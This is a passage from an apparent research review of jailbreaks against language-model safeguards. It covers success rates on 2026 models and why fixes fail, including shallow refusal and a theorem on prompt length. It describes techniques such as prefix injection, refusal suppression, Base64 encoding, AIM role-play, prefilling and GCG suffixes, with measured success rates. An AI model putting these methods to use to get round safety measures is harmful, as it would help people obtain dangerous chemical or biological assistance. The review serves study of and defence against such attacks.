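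The problem is worst in biology, where the judges missed about a third of real successes. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average and would not count as universal. The judges must miss fewer successes on some attacks, because Timm and colleagues found ten expert-designed universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. They found none for Grok 4.5, which may reflect better safeguards, but the judges may also have missed some. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

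The judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Nikolić and colleagues had found that some jailbreaks make answers much less accurate. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so they do not expect it to provide much protection. They also doubt that it could explain such a large gap between models.

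The two companies whose models had no universal jailbreaks had spent more than a year developing layered defences. Anthropic had used its safeguard classifiers since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI had introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues consider these models much more robust than their predecessors, though still imperfect.

### Open-weight models in 2026

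Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on the same layers of defense. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters or cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. According to Davies, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones in the Institute's tests.

*Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes attacks that needed little skill and succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes, much as the old AIM prompt had worked on DeepSeek-V3.

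Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they started every reply with the same short text, a technique called prefilling. This fixed attack needed no search.

### Results from November 2026

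Tests of the newest closed models show lower but nonzero success rates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) examined how OpenAI's model responded to a set of biological misuse requests under different safeguards. An early version rarely refused when the separate classifiers were disabled, but every version refused throughout the assessment when the full production safeguards were on. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

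SecureBio measured refusals here, not resistance to jailbreaks, but its result shows how a test of the complete product can hide a weakness in one layer. An attacker who got past the classifiers protecting the early version would have met little resistance on those requests.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. The attempts include single messages and longer conversations.

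| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are rates for one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about half the time, though the real figure is probably lower.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. They broke every model in the ranking, at rates from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants never broke a model. Gray Swan's contests collect prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, so these rates may not measure jailbreaks alone. The company also has a commercial interest in the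 subject, since it makes the Cygnet defence that Li and colleagues' testers broke in 2024.

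## Why fixing known attacks left new ones open

Developers blocked one form of jailbreak after another in 2023 and 2024, yet new forms kept working. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. (They are not the Wei and colleagues who compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1.)

Competing objectives arise because developers train an assistant to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the assistant to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence. Refusing that harmless instruction would go against the assistant's training to be helpful, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. In refusal suppression, the prompt sets style rules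 that forbid the usual words of a refusal.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training. For example, a model may understand a harmful request written in Base64 but fail to refuse it, because its safety training included no Base64 requests.

### Twenty-eight attacks on GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's searches for weaknesses, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent.

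| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3 | 0 |
| Prefix injection | 22 | 0 |
| Prefix injection with only "Hello!" as the opening | 6 | 0 |
| Refusal suppression | 25 | 16 |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34 | 38 |
| Base64 for the request only | 9 | 0 |
| AIM, a public role-play prompt | 75 | 0 |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56 | 66 |
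| The same three with further demands on style and content | 94 | 81 |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

The attack in the last row also reached 100% on GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues call it adaptive, but it is closer to a fixed list with up to 28 tries per request, because none of the attacks on the list changed in response to a refusal.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* also tested the three leading attacks on 317 new requests, which GPT-4 had written and which both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. To avoid tuning the attacks to these requests, the researchers did not look at them until they had collected the replies. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude.

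The altered versions of each attack test whether the proposed mechanism matters. Reversing the rules in refusal suppression cut its successes on GPT-4 from eight requests to none. Changing the reply's required opening to "Hello!" in another attack cut successes from seven to two. The first drop is unlikely to be chance, but the second could be. Base64 worked much better when the reply was encoded too. Wei and colleagues infer that the first words of a reply help steer the model towards a refusal if it can read them easily.

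Claude 1.3 gives the clearest example of a narrow fix. It refused every request in every role-play prompt, including AIM, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless request inside the same prompts, much as the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 later refused simple sums. Yet the combined attacks, which put the same requests in another form, worked on most of them.

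Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. The causes are also so broad that almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to one of them after the fact. They are more convincing when used to predict results, for example that a small change of form will make a blocked prompt work again, as misspellings did in Shen and colleagues' tests.

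### Why a larger model is not enough

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger would not remove either cause. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers reward, and RLHF usually penalises a model of any size for moving too far from its original behaviour. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, and safety training would have to cover all of them. Base64, for example, worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and Chu and colleagues found the same. Similarly, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

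In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size directly, on models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly used classification tasks, such as recognising spam, because wrong answers are unambiguous. Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. In one model family, GCG fooled the smallest model on almost every film review and the largest on less than 20%. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of the size.

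Training against attacks improved resistance far more than increasing model size did. Howe and colleagues repeatedly ran GCG against each model and trained it on the results, and on several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. The training attacks always put the optimised string at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the string was moved slightly earlier, but no model of any size resisted reliably when it was moved to the beginning. Only the string's position had changed, so this is a small, controlled example of training that fails to cover a new form of an attack.

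### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a more specific account of what safety training changes. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h₁, h₂, h₃, … to a request x is

π(h₁, h₂, h₃, … | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can make a complete harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the chance that the model begins one. The model may still be likely to continue a harmful answer once something has started it.

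Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example replies do not write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. RLHF scores the model on its own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. The predictions of the two versions differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Starting the reply with a refusal was also enough to make a base model look safe. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal.

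The chat version of Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

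The model lost little of its general usefulness. Prefilling almost stopped working, so shallow refusal explains that attack well. It explains GCG less completely, because GCG's suffixes still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. Qi and colleagues also expect that attacks adapted to the new training might defeat it. For instance, an attacker could search for a suffix that makes a longer stretch of the harmful answer likely.

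Later work suggests that shallow refusal results from particular training methods. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did, and it made models more resistant to prefilling. Models also seem to retain the information they would need to stop partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at that marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the further the reply had gone. Some developers have still not fixed shallow refusal, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's weakness to prefilling shows.

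Shallow refusal explains why it helps an attacker so much to get the model to start its reply agreeably, but mismatched generalisation better explains why a question in the past tense gets such a start.

### A theorem on what prompts can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, making bad behaviour rare cannot protect a model against every prompt. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

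P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

in which P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the small initial weight of the bad part. A prompt s changes the odds between them to

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Text that P₋ would be much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋. The theorem assumes that each further sentence drawn from P₋ favours it by at least β on average, measured as a difference in log probability. It also assumes that P₋ stays bad after any prompt, with an expected behaviour score of at most γ on a scale from −1 to 1. There is then a prompt of about

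(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

The result is discouraging because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad part becomes rarer. If β is 5, ε is 0.1 and α is one in a billion, five sentences are enough. Making the bad part a million times rarer raises the number only to eight. Adding a fixed safety instruction or choosing the best of several replies also lengthens the required prompt, but doesn't rule out a prompt that works.

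Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. A few sentences written by the copy were enough to shift the original model's behaviour. Their main test concerned a personality trait, agreeableness, and did not involve dangerous requests. They also estimated that β was about five times larger after RLHF than before it, and conjectured that training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

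Real assistants depart from the assumptions in several ways:

- A nonzero chance of a harmful answer is not enough for the theorem. The model must contain a distinct bad component that stays bad whatever the prompt, and nobody has shown that a commercial assistant does.
- The proof covers the next sentence. An attacker who wants a long, correct set of instructions needs much more.
- An attacker cannot sample from P₋ directly, and the theorem gives no limit on the cost of finding a substitute. The prompt must also fit in the context window.
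- The model's weights stay fixed and it works alone. A separate classifier that blocks the prompt or the reply is outside the proof.

The many-shot results partly fit this picture, because safety training only lengthened the prompt an attacker needed, as a smaller α with the same β would. However, Anil and colleagues measured a power law, which is slower than the exponential shift that a constant β implies. Wolf and colleagues do allow for a β that shrinks as the prompt grows.

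### Combining attacks that fail alone

If safety training covers separate tricks but not their combinations, combining tricks should help an attacker. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own reply. The table alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%), and all three together succeeded in five (71.4%).

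This is weak support. The percentages are shares of seven categories, so chance could plausibly produce the difference between one and five. Shida and colleagues report no results for the persona or the self-rating alone, and the table plus the self-rating did as well as all three. They suggest that the combination overloads the model's reasoning about safety, but they did not measure this.

In FAR.AI's much larger test, random combinations of known techniques produced universal jailbreaks for two of the four models and none for the other two. A model can evidently resist most combinations without being trained on every one.

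### The same pattern in image classifiers

Researchers had seen defences fail in this way before chat assistants existed. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner showed early on that adapted attacks could evade all ten detection methods they examined.

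Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven worked by making the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, which stopped the standard search but left the classifier's errors in place. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly by estimating the gradients in other ways. By 2020 most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all 13 defences they chose without needing new techniques. The developers of those 13 had often tested them by reusing an attack designed for a different defence.

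One method, adversarial training, partly withstood Athalye and colleagues' attacks. It trains the classifier on attacked images, and it kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on the same set with better training and more computing power. They predict that accuracy will plateau near 90% and estimate that human accuracy would plateau at about the same level, because some attacked images no longer show the original object.

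Jailbreaks are harder to defend against than image attacks, partly because a jailbreak can contain any text, while an image attacker may change each pixel only slightly. *Position* adds that "harmful" has no formal definition, so developers cannot train against a precise measure of it. Jailbreaks are easier to defend against in that the developer only has to prevent certain outputs, whatever the input, though *Position* argues that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

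### Is the weakness a matter of investment?

The strongest objection to all these explanations is that experts now need hours rather than minutes to break the best-defended assistants. If the weakness were built into how developers train models, their extra effort should not have helped so much. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, robustness also correlated more with developers' effort than with models' capability.

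*Position*, which first appeared in early 2025, replies that newer models do better on average but have barely improved in the worst case, since most still produce harmful answers under some attack. That is right about whether a jailbreak exists but less persuasive about the effort needed to find one, because seven hours of a skilled attacker's time also measures how well a system holds up under determined attack.

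Mismatched generalisation is consistent with jailbreaks taking more effort to find. If refusals fail on inputs that training never covered, a developer who covers more of them will stop more attacks, and an attacker will need longer to find a gap. Gains should also be uneven across subjects, as the Institute found. Wei and colleagues also claim that the range of possible attacks grows with capability, but this has less support, since capability made little difference in the Institute's tests.

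Because safety and helpfulness are competing objectives, a model that resists jailbreaks better should, in principle, be less helpful. Deniz and colleagues found this on average, but Claude 4.5 was an exception, so a given gain in safety does not always reduce helpfulness by the same amount. A separate classifier can avoid much of this conflict because it does not have to follow the user's instructions. If it reads the reply as it appears, it also makes up for a shallow refusal by stopping an answer that has already begun.

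The theorem by Wolf and colleagues concerns the length of an attack prompt, so it is compatible with almost any amount of work to find one. Rising attack times therefore cannot refute it, but it gives no reason to expect that attacks will stay easy to find.

Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they studied, attackers gained if both they and defenders doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued. That forecast is based on small classifiers under one kind of attack, and it may not hold for commercial assistants.

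If investment is the whole explanation, enough of it should eventually stop expert attackers who adapt to the defence. The best evidence that it might is Anthropic's test of its newer classifiers, which produced no universal jailbreak. However, the Institute had broken every system it tested, and participants in Gray Swan's contest broke every ranked model at least occasionally. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only with fixed attacks, so a more decisive test would give specialists weeks to redesign their attacks against those models.
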